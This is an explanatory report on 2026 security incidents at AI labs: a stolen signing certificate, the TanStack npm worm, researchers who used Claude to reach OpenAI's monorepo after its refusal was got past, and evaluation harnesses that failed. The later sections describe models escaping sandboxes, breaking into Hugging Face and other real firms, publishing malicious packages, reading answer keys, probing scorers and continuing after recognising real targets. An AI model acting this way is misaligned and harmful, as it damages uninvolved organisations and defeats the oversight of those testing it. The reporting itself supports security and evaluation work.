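A criminal with OpenAI's certificate could use it to sign a fake ChatGPT app that steals passwords, and a Mac would identify the app as OpenAI's software. The criminal would need a convincing imitation and a way to get people to download it, but no knowledge of how ChatGPT works. The attack would harm ordinary users even if OpenAI's source code stayed secret.

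Notarization makes a fake harder to produce but doesn't rule one out, because OpenAI's workflow also had access to its notarization material and a scan for known malware can miss new malware. OpenAI therefore worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. After that, a Mac would block a newly made fake unless its user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed the earlier notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

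The last step was to revoke the certificate, which disables genuine apps as well as fake ones. Apple's *Developer ID* says that apps signed with a revoked certificate can no longer be installed and installed copies will not open. OpenAI gave Mac users until 8 May to update, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse. The delay was reasonable because the block on notarization already covered most of the risk.

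Some people did not update in time. heise's *Alleged malware* reports that Macs began to flag old copies of ChatGPT as malware and sometimes moved them to the trash. The copies were genuine, and the warnings resulted from a measure meant to help people recognise real OpenAI software.

### The TanStack attack of 11 May

Three days after the deadline, a different attack reached OpenAI through TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. The same day, Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a detailed account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces.

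TanStack automatically tested code that strangers proposed, and the test shared a store of saved files with the process that builds official releases. This attacker's malicious code moved through that store from the test into a release build. There it obtained a temporary token that npm accepts as proof that an upload comes from the project, so the attacker did not need a maintainer's password. The proposed code named its author as "claude", an invented identity with no link to Anthropic.

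The release builds failed their tests and never reached the official publishing step, but the malware had already used the token to upload packages itself. According to the postmortem, an outside researcher raised the alarm about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own. Linsley considers the failed tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the packages because other packages depended on them, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove them.

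The malware belonged to a family of worms called Mini Shai-Hulud. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then tried to republish any other packages its victim maintained. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, counts more than 170 affected packages, including some published under Mistral's name.

The two attacks on OpenAI's suppliers probably came from different groups. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, attributes the TanStack attack to TeamPCP. SecurityWeek reports that experts have linked the Axios attack to North Korea, and Datadog Security Labs found that its methods did not match TeamPCP's earlier work. Both attacks also hit many other organisations, so neither is good evidence that anyone targeted OpenAI specifically.

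### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices. It then gained access to a limited set of internal source code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took "only limited credential material" from the repositories, and no other information or code.

OpenAI found no evidence that the attack had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had altered its software. The attack did not affect customers' passwords or the API keys that let their programs use OpenAI's models. The company also found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no malicious software signed in its name.

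The affected repositories contained signing certificates. The main text of the statement lists certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and its question-and-answer section adds Android. OpenAI does not make clear whether the attackers copied the certificates or only had access to the repositories that held them. The company treated the certificates as compromised, re-signed all of its applications and again blocked new notarizations under the old Mac certificate.

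Mac users who had updated by 8 May had to update again by 12 June, when OpenAI would revoke the replacement certificate too. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

OpenAI's account of what the attackers took is fairly credible. The company said it had confirmed that the attackers took no code, which is stronger than saying it had found no evidence of theft, and the worm was built to collect credentials. But OpenAI made the statement only two days after the attack, too early to rule out later misuse of a credential it had overlooked.

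The software company Grafana Labs made that mistake after the same attack. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), its build machines ran the malicious code at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, within about a minute of the first upload. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but missed one. On 14 May an attacker used that credential to start copying Grafana's repositories, and eventually copied all of them. Grafana then received a ransom demand and refused to pay.

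Grafana could also reasonably have issued a reassuring statement on 13 May, because the attacker had not yet used the credential it missed. OpenAI, however, replaced every credential in the affected repositories, not only those it knew the attackers had taken. It also ended the affected users' sessions, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm. These steps made a repeat of Grafana's experience less likely, if OpenAI had correctly identified which repositories the worm had reached.

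The two employees' permissions also limited the damage, because the malware could use only the access they already had. The damage from a similar attack would therefore depend partly on how much of OpenAI's code an ordinary employee can open.

### The protections had not reached the two devices

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in stronger protection for credentials in its build pipeline, a minimum age for new packages, and software that checks where packages come from. By 11 May, the two employees' devices had not received the new settings. OpenAI wrote that those settings would have prevented the download.

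Researchers identified the malicious TanStack packages within about half an hour, so a minimum package age of one day would almost certainly have kept them off a device. Fast detection alone would not have been enough, as Grafana's experience shows.

Companies have good reasons to introduce such settings gradually. A minimum age can delay an urgent security fix, and a sudden change can stop developers from working. But 41 days had passed since the Axios attack, and these two devices had access to repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI could have updated devices with that access first, or moved the certificates out of the repositories. The April incident had already shown the consequences a compromised certificate would have, though it came through a build workflow rather than an employee's computer.

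The software that checks where packages come from might not have helped, because the malicious TanStack packages came from TanStack's own release system.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a package was built. It names the source repository, the build instructions and the service that ran them. Developers can use it to check that an npm package came from the project it appears to come from.

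The signature relies on a temporary token rather than a password or a permanent key. The service that runs a build can issue this token when the build starts, and the token identifies the repository and the build instructions. A public signing service called Sigstore checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate containing the same details, and records the certificate in a public log. An outsider who uploads an imitation from another computer cannot get a token for the real repository.

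The real version 1.14.0 of Axios had an npm record showing that it came from the project's automated build. The attackers uploaded 1.14.1 directly from the maintainer's account, so it had no such record. A tool that checked whether each new version of Axios came from the same build system as the last one could have rejected 1.14.1.

The TanStack packages would have passed the same check. The attacker's code ran inside the official build and used the official token, so the malicious packages had attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository, its release instructions and GitHub's build service.

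npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* says that an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it".

Kurmi reported that the packages carried valid attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3, which made the standard look broken. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds so that one build cannot plant files in another's store or reach the secrets used for signing, both of which TanStack's attacker did.

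SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its reply is convincing because the Level 3 requirements explicitly forbid this kind of interference between builds. Level 3 makes the record of a build more reliable, but it does not show that a package is safe, because a well-isolated service will still build malicious source code if someone gets it into the repository. SLSA also acknowledges that the standard does not cover the unsafe test of strangers' code, where the attack began.

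The build history held better evidence of trouble than the attestations did. Both builds that published malicious packages had failed, and a failed build should not publish anything. Standard tools for checking provenance do not look for this, but SLSA estimates that an alert for it would have exposed the attack within minutes.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported on 28 August that attackers had published ten malicious versions of another JavaScript package, all with valid provenance. Any company that had responded to the TanStack attack only by requiring a provenance attestation would have accepted these versions.

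## How outsiders and employees could reach OpenAI's internal code

Two months after the TanStack attack, three outside researchers who had started from OpenAI's public help forum took over an employee's account. They found that the account led to the monorepo where OpenAI keeps most of its code.

### From a help forum to the monorepo

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) dates the work to between 23 and 25 July 2026. The three researchers, cited here by their online names, work for the security startup Hacktron AI. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the events in June, but the researchers' timeline and most other reports give July.

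OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a discussion program whose maker also hosts the site. Discourse passed some uploaded images to libheif, a software library that reads the iPhone's default photo format. The forum server's copy of libheif had a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the server.

A fix for the flaw in libheif had existed for about a year, but the library's developers had not documented it as a security fix, and Debian, the Linux system the forum ran on, had not added it to the version it supplied. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, treats this as an ordinary failure to patch. However, OpenAI would have had difficulty noticing the outdated library because it was on a server that another company ran.

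By about 06:00 UTC on 25 July, the researchers controlled the forum. Between 08:00 and 10:00 they reported the problem to OpenAI's bug bounty programme. Later that day they used an employee's account to reach the monorepo, added this to their report, and stopped at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 that it had fixed its side of the problem, roughly 14 hours after the first report. News coverage such as CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* stressed that the whole project took less than 72 hours.

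OpenAI fixed the flaw quickly, 14 hours after someone reported it. Until then, any customer or employee who had logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. It is unclear how long they had been at risk.

Reports also differ on whether the researchers had permission. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, calls the operation authorised testing because the researchers were taking part in the bounty programme. OpenAI paid them $6,500 but said that the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the payment was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. The exclusion is understandable, since the server belonged to a supplier, but it also discouraged honest researchers from finding out what an attacker could reach from the forum.

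### Why a forum login could open private code

The researchers passed through four systems, each with a normal reason to be connected to the next.

| System | Ordinary purpose | What let the researchers go further |
|---|---|---|
| Help forum | Public discussion of OpenAI's products | The unpatched image library |
| Single sign-on | One login for several OpenAI services | A misconfiguration that made forum logins useful elsewhere |
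| Codex account | Programming help for an employee | The employee's connection to OpenAI's GitHub |
| GitHub | Storage for the company's code | A single repository for most of that code |

When someone chooses "Sign in with OpenAI" on the forum, the sign-on system issues a token that identifies them. This token should work only on the forum. The researchers found that forum tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and that some belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI then reduced what forum tokens could do, 第一财经 reports. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company cancelled the affected tokens and login sessions.

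ChatGPT and Codex accounts are valuable partly because people connect them to other services. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) lists GitHub, Slack and Outlook among the services the researchers might have reached. They tested only GitHub. The employee had already given Codex access to OpenAI's repositories, so the researchers could send Codex instructions and have it carry them out.

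When a company's forum shares a login with its programming tools, the forum's importance to security depends on everything an attacker can reach from it. A security team that ranked systems by the information they store would wrongly put the forum near the bottom of the list because its posts are public.

The sign-on system's flaw was the more serious of the two for OpenAI. If the forum's tokens had worked only on the forum, the researchers would have controlled nothing more than a discussion site. Updating the image library would have blocked this attack, but any later flaw in Discourse could have exposed the same employee accounts.

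### How much of the work Claude did

The researchers chose the target themselves. They suspected the forum's login could lead to other OpenAI services and decided to look for a weakness in how Discourse handled images. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the image library, and it found that some security fixes were missing.

Turning the flaw into a reliable attack was harder, and *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 struggled to do it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 while the researchers were still working, and the new model succeeded within about four hours on a Discourse site they had set up for testing. Claude had at first refused to write an attack on a remote server, so its safeguards delayed the researchers but did not stop them.

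Trent argues that Claude got too much credit in the headlines, since people chose the target and OpenAI's sign-on system let them in. He is right that stricter sign-on would have protected the code whatever tools the attackers had. But the model still made a practical difference, because one version of Claude had failed to exploit the flaw and the next succeeded within days, with no change in OpenAI's defences.

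Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the team as three ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions, according to *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, 张's Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's story. That description understates their advantages, because they had studied Discourse before and used a special version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security professionals.

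Restricting powerful models to approved professionals may not keep criminals from using them for long. 张 cites the security company ThreatDown, which found criminals selling access to similar accounts for as little as $800. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who reviewed Hacktron's report, estimated that until last year only a few thousand experts could find flaws of this kind.

### What the researchers saw

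To prove that they had reached the monorepo, the researchers had Codex open a pull request (a proposal to change code) that would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to their social media accounts to a documentation file. OpenAI did not accept it. The request was number 1,186,742, an indication of how much work passes through the repository.

Accounts differ on whether rootxharsh and colleagues read any code. They write that they chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive, and Plumb reports that they stopped before reading the source code. But 张 says they read files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised they might come across sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of code changes and of information about private repositories.

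The researchers probably saw a little of OpenAI's internal code, at least while preparing a change to an existing file. OpenAI has the best evidence because it can check its access records, although it has an interest in reporting a small number. No account suggests that the researchers copied code in bulk.

A criminal with the same access might have found OpenAI's code easier to read than to alter. GitHub lets companies require a review and automatic checks before anyone adds a change to the main code. Plumb points out that these rules do not affect what an account can see. GitHub's read permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company cannot use them to limit an employee to certain folders of a monorepo.

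### Employees had warned about the monorepo

OpenAI staff had raised this problem years earlier. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story that AsiaOne published in November, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one repository.

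Some employees began raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Staff also warned that monitoring of model tests was weak, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

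The five people are anonymous, and former or current employees may have grievances. But the Hacktron intrusion supports their main point, since outsiders reached the monorepo through one employee's account. The intrusion does not show how many of OpenAI's projects that employee could have read about, or how easily a foreign government could have gained the same access.

Wide access matters because one account can expose many projects. Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers and 50 projects, and each programmer works on three. In a monorepo, any one of the 1,000 accounts gives access to all 50 projects. If each project has its own repository, an account gives access to only three projects, and only about 60 accounts give access to any particular project.

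Suppose also that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over any given account in a year. The chance that the attacker reaches a particular project is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, with the monorepo, and 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6 percent, with separate repositories.

The calculation assumes that account takeovers are independent. But OpenAI's sign-on flaw put every employee who had logged in to the forum at risk at the same time. Separate repositories would have helped much less against an attacker who used several of those accounts.

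### Did the monorepo contain OpenAI's secrets?

AsiaOne also reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The company added that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights.

The Wall Street Journal's sources, as quoted by Deutscher, described the contents differently, saying that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". 张 explains that these are methods for making models faster and more efficient. The sources agreed with OpenAI that the repository did not contain the weights. The Express Tribune says the monorepo holds the core code for all of OpenAI's AI systems, which contradicts the company's reply and seems to be an exaggeration.

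Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The Journal's sources were describing the repository that Hacktron reached in July, while OpenAI was answering questions in November. One of Reuters' five sources confirmed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work, and some of that work may have moved between those dates. Both accounts could also be true, because OpenAI said it keeps "much" of its most sensitive work elsewhere, and the rest may still be in the monorepo.

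The monorepo therefore probably contained methods a competitor would want, but not everything needed to reproduce OpenAI's models. Such methods can be worth more than a coding agent's source code. For example, a method that cut training costs by 10 percent could save $100 million a year for a rival that spent $1 billion a year on training, even if the rival never obtained OpenAI's weights. The rival would still have to understand the method and make it work on its own systems.

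### AI agents can find their way through a confusing codebase

The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo, which Reuters describes as dense and complicated, once gave the company some protection and may have deterred some attackers. A thief who did not know internal project names might have spent weeks finding anything useful, risking discovery the whole time.

Coding agents make this search much faster. A person skimming 20,000 lines a day would need 1,000 days to get through a repository of 20 million lines. An agent can search the repository without reading all of it, by looking for likely terms, opening the files it finds, and following references between files. It can also split the search among subagents. Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group told Plumb that agents can locate important code and configurations much faster than a human attacker working by hand.

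In the Hacktron case, the stolen account also gave access to Codex, an agent designed to help programmers understand and change unfamiliar code. Codex already had permission to open the repository. An attacker could have asked it where OpenAI kept a certain method and how the method worked, without downloading the repository or knowing how OpenAI organises it.

An agent's searches can leave records, but a company would have trouble using them to tell an attack from normal work. A sudden series of questions about unrelated projects might look suspicious, but employees also use agents this way when they join a new team. Confusing code may do little to slow an attacker who has a good agent, and it slows down the company's own staff.

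### Allegations about an internal search tool

An employee may be able to find internal information with tools the company already provides. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne, a court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The engineer's lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

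The alleged searches were about people and travel, not source code, but the same kind of tool can make any widely available information easier to exploit. One document may list a meeting's participants, another may give its date, and a Slack message may mention who is replacing a sick colleague. An employee with access to all three once had to know they existed, but an AI search tool can find them and combine them into one answer.

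Even if the tool shows employees only what they already have permission to read, it lets them learn far more in an afternoon. Permissions that seemed harmless when few people used them can become risky once searching takes a few seconds. Reuters' sources had a similar concern about OpenAI's research documents, many of which the company used to keep on GitHub and Slack.

### Why labs keep internal access open

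Wide access helps both programmers and researchers. A programmer who changes a shared component in a monorepo can find every product that uses it and update them all together. With separate repositories, the programmer may not be able to see some of those products, and the change may break them. Researchers cannot always predict which colleague's work will help with their own, so limiting their access to what they need requires someone to guess in advance what that will be.

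Coding agents add to these benefits because an agent with access to the whole codebase can trace an error from one product into another, which an agent confined to one repository cannot do. The same access would help an intruder's agent just as much. Plumb quotes the analyst Carmi Levy, who warns that a monorepo can become a "monolithic target" when one account has broad access.

Restrictions also take up staff time. If 2,000 employees each spent 15 minutes a week requesting access and answering requests, the company would lose 500 hours a week, about the work of 12 full-time employees. Delays could do more harm than that, because a researcher who waits two days for permission to read a file may give up on an idea or duplicate a colleague's work.

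Competition makes companies less willing to accept these drawbacks. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from foreign adversaries. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but this wouldn't happen if all of them tightened access together. Reuters notes that extra security could also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings.

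DePue describes the pressure on managers well but leaves out how a theft would affect a company's lead. A lab that spends a year developing a more efficient method gains little if a competitor can copy it in a week. Some security therefore helps a company stay ahead, even if it slows daily work. Managers may still underinvest in it, because they see delays every day but may never find out about a theft.

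Putting off security work can also disrupt other work later. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, which must have delayed other projects. Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

OpenAI's separate repositories for sensitive work are a reasonable compromise, since most employees can keep using the monorepo. Deciding what belongs in the separate repositories is difficult, however. Model weights are easy to identify, but a valuable research idea may begin as a few lines in a shared file and a conversation on Slack, months before anyone knows it needs protecting.

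## Failures of evaluation harnesses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, the same month outside researchers reached OpenAI's monorepo, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar cases. An evaluation harness is supposed to keep a model inside its test and produce a score that reflects the model's ability. The harnesses in these cases failed to do that, though nobody had leaked or stolen them.

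### How known answers distort a score

A test measures ability only if the model has to work out the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a model can solve 40 percent of them. If it already knows the answers to 20 typical tasks, it passes those 20 and solves 72 of the other 180. It then scores 92 out of 200, or 46 percent, though its ability has not changed.

A model with a true pass rate of p that has the answers to a share f of the tasks will score about p + f(1 − p). With a true rate of 40 percent and answers to 10 percent of the tasks, that is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.46. The same leak adds only 1 point at a true rate of 90 percent, because a strong model would have solved most of the leaked tasks anyway. The leak therefore narrows the gap in scores between weak and strong models when all of them have the answers. It can also put a weaker model ahead if no other model has them,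 as when the 40 percent model outscores one with a true rate of 43 percent.

A scorer is sensitive for a similar reason, since a model that knows exactly what the scorer checks may be able to pass without doing the task. Tasks and scorers are also harder to replace than a password, because new ones take time to write and test, and their scores are not directly comparable with older ones.

Models can also find the answers while a test is running. In 71 percent of Liu and Han's early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and ran their comparison of harnesses offline. If the model in the example copied the answers to 71 percent of its tasks and every copied answer passed, it would score about 83 percent.

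Looking up a fix is not obviously misconduct, since a sensible programmer would check whether somebody had already repaired the bug. The fault was in a set-up that gave models access to the answers. Cutting off internet access solves only part of the problem, because a model may have learned a published fix during training, and the record of the run may not show that.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a similar case. The testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with benchmark software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test environment blocked most of the web but allowed access to GitHub for software package maintenance. The benchmark's answers were also on GitHub, and the model read them instead of solving the task.

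### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

OpenAI's ExploitGym test measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The models worked in a sandbox whose only intended link to the outside was an internal service for installing software packages.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

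In a technical report the following month, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems and had taken full control of at least one machine. They had also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, although agents had gained administrator access to parts of its research network.

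Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had identified the attacker, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. OpenAI had turned off such filters for the models that carried out the attack.

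*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by staff of the evaluation group METR and of Redwood Research, found that the agents mainly sought to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first statement had described the models as looking for the test's solutions. The study's account is probably better, because it draws on more than a thousand transcripts and OpenAI's statement was preliminary. The finding suggests that a scorer's code can be as attractive a target as an answer key.

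OpenAI's report lists impossible tasks in ExploitGym as one of the causes. Impossible tasks lower a model's score, unlike leaks, which raise it. If 20 of the 200 tasks in the earlier example had no solution, the model would pass 72 and score 36 percent. A persistent model given an impossible task also has nothing left to try except getting around the test. Writing a reference solution for every task, as Anthropic advises, would reveal the impossible ones before any model attempted them.

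After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT users get could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. A test that removes those protections therefore needs stronger isolation than the product does.

### The alerts and warnings that came first

Agents had also escaped before July. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began using the package service to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

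The package service crashed on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and changed how agents could use such services. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alert went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face went public.

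Two OpenAI employees had told top executives months before that they were worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times saw their emails, and The Straits Times carried its story of 29 September. Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Straits Times summarises OpenAI's response as a commitment to safety and to acting promptly on reported issues.

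The emails are strong evidence that the warnings existed, since they do not depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI's general assurance is hard to reconcile with its 27 June decision. The company concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Better monitoring might not have been enough. The tools raised an alert in June, and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the agents' messages were. Deadline pressure could explain why staff hesitated to stop a run, but no public evidence links the executives' reply to the decision to let this test continue.

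### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into real organisations in six of these runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents. All six involved test environments at Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv.

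Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online without either company noticing, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two.

Four of the runs hit the same company, whose website happened to share a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but continued. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the victim was real.

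Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's developers had been hit by the same kind of supply-chain attack in the spring, but this time a model under test launched it.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is not reassuring, because a single run can harm a company unconnected to the test, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected anything. The count was also too low. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. One of those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January 2026.

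Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity, so the total is seven runs in four incidents.

### Did Claude take the real internet for a simulation?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In its reasoning, Claude had repeatedly described the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

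Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. Those copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

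Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and these experiments support that view better than the original transcripts could. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always described the environment as simulated before doing harm. This time it was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

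Under the revised diagnosis, the harness remains partly at fault. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. The open connection made the attacks possible, and the model's tendencies determined how far they went.

Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's biased reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

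### What Meta has and has not confirmed

Meta confirmed a related case on 5 August. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of its models internet access during a test, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison (2026). The model then exploited a security flaw at another company. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta said this company's website had the same name as the test's fictional target.

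A day earlier, on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed the same coincidence, in which one of its models at Irregular broke into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. Irregular may have given several labs the same exercise, and the victim may even have been the same company each time, but none of the labs has said so.

In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites one person who said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta has not confirmed this.

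Accounts differ on whether Meta has confirmed which model it was. ComplexDiscovery writes that Meta confirmed it was Muse Spark 1.1, while the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry says that Meta had not publicly confirmed this. The database's account fits better with Meta's quoted statement, which mentions only "one of our models".

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported on 6 August that Meta had promised a full retrospective. Meta had not released one when ComplexDiscovery compared the cases. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what the model did inside the other company or whether it showed any sign of recognising that the target was real.

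### A broken boundary and a missing one

OpenAI's models broke through a boundary, while at Irregular the boundary was missing. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and relied partly on instructions to keep agents within the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 sustained, unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence the maintainers of real open-source projects. AISI had specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the open internet.

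| Test | Internet access | What happened | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | Package service only | Models exploited an unknown flaw | Hugging Face |
| Tests at Irregular | None intended, but open by mistake | Models used the open connection | Anthropic, reviewing old runs |
| AISI's exercise | Open on purpose | Models went beyond the permitted targets | AISI, three days after the test began |
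| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | A short list of sites | The model read the answers on GitHub | Frontier Security |

When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, it stressed that its models had used an open path and basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's had found a new flaw to get out. The contrast is accurate, though Anthropic had an interest in drawing it. It matters for future incidents because a sandbox that held last year's models may not hold next year's, even if it is carefully configured.

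The distinction between a missing boundary and a broken one is much less useful for assigning blame. A missing boundary is easier to prevent, since somebody only has to check from inside the test machine whether the internet is reachable. The mistake at Irregular went unnoticed from at least January to July. OpenAI faced a harder technical problem, but it also had about six weeks' warning that agents could get out through the package service.

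Anthropic's prompt did not work as a control. By Macedo's definition, a control has to hold whether or not the model cooperates, and the prompt's sentence about internet access did not restrain Claude. That sentence probably made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat every real system it encountered as part of the game. Anthropic has said that a prompt specifying which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

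These incidents also bear on how much a source code leak matters. OpenAI pointed out that its models got into real systems without the source code. The agents took Hugging Face's four private repositories, among other things, but had not used them to get in.

### Three labs with one contractor

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in 2025 and counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. One misconfigured environment at Irregular led to break-ins by models from all three clients.

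Sharing a contractor makes labs more likely to have incidents at the same time, but does not by itself change the average number of labs affected. Suppose, for illustration, that each contractor independently has a 5 percent chance in a given year of leaving a test online by mistake, and that a mistake affects all its clients. If three labs use separate contractors, the chance that at least one lab has an incident is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent, and the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If they share a contractor, both chances are 5 percent.

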